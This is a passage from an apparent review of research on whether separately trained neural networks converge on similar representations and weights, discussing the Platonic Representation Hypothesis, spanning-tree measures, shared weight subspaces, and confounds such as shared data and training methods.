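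The trend also weakens for newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. It did not hold when they used science, mathematics and reasoning tests, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. Longer captions raised the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

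*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons confused the question of whether agreement is local or global with the question of whether it concerns relationships or distances. The paper measures global relationships using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Larger models shared more of these links, even after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to agree.

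This result partly repeats the nearest-neighbour results, because a minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by image and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

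### Shared directions in the weights

Networks might also resemble one another in their weights. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that, in each layer, the weights of many networks with the same architecture are close to combinations of a small set of common directions. The evidence comes from about 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 Vision Transformers (image models), and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

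The 500 adapters are the weakest evidence for universality because each is a small, low-rank change to the weights of the same pretrained model, so the directions they share may come from that model. Networks that start from different random weights provide a better test, and the paper reports that its full-weight comparisons include different initialisations.

Even then, networks that share a subspace may not share a solution. Two $S_5$ networks could have input weights within the same 17 directions but combine those directions differently. Conversely, reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices without changing what it computes, so two networks can have the same features without similar weights. Huh and colleagues note that separately trained networks with the same architecture often have compatible weights only after this reordering.

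### What else could make networks look alike?

Overlapping training data could also explain why networks learn similar representations, without a shared model of reality. Image captions and other web text come from the same culture and often describe the same kinds of objects, and Koepke and colleagues would expect this overlap to produce agreement on broad categories. Whether it undermines universality depends on the claim. In the group tasks, every network learns the same multiplication table, and the question is whether they represent it in the same way. Shared data is a more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis, because the networks could be converging on the habits of people who post on the internet rather than on a model of reality.

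*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection. It accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data, but argues that this convergence alone would not establish a single underlying reality. It disputes only what the measurements imply.

The training method can also make representations more or less alike without changing what the network computes. If we double one coordinate of a representation and halve the weights that multiply it, the output stays the same, but the distances between the representations of different inputs change. Shi and colleagues studied this in linear autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, the distances agreed in none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size they tried. With weight decay or small starting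 weights, the distances agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Networks may therefore learn similar representations partly because they are trained in similar ways.

High similarity doesn't show that networks compute in the same way either, as the Clock and the Pizza illustrate. A similarity score compares where two networks place their inputs, but not how later layers use those positions. Researchers can test how later layers use them by replacing hidden states, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, but this requires a specific hypothesis about the representation. The helix is such a hypothesis for numbers, but nobody has a comparable description of the neighbourhoods that image and language models share.
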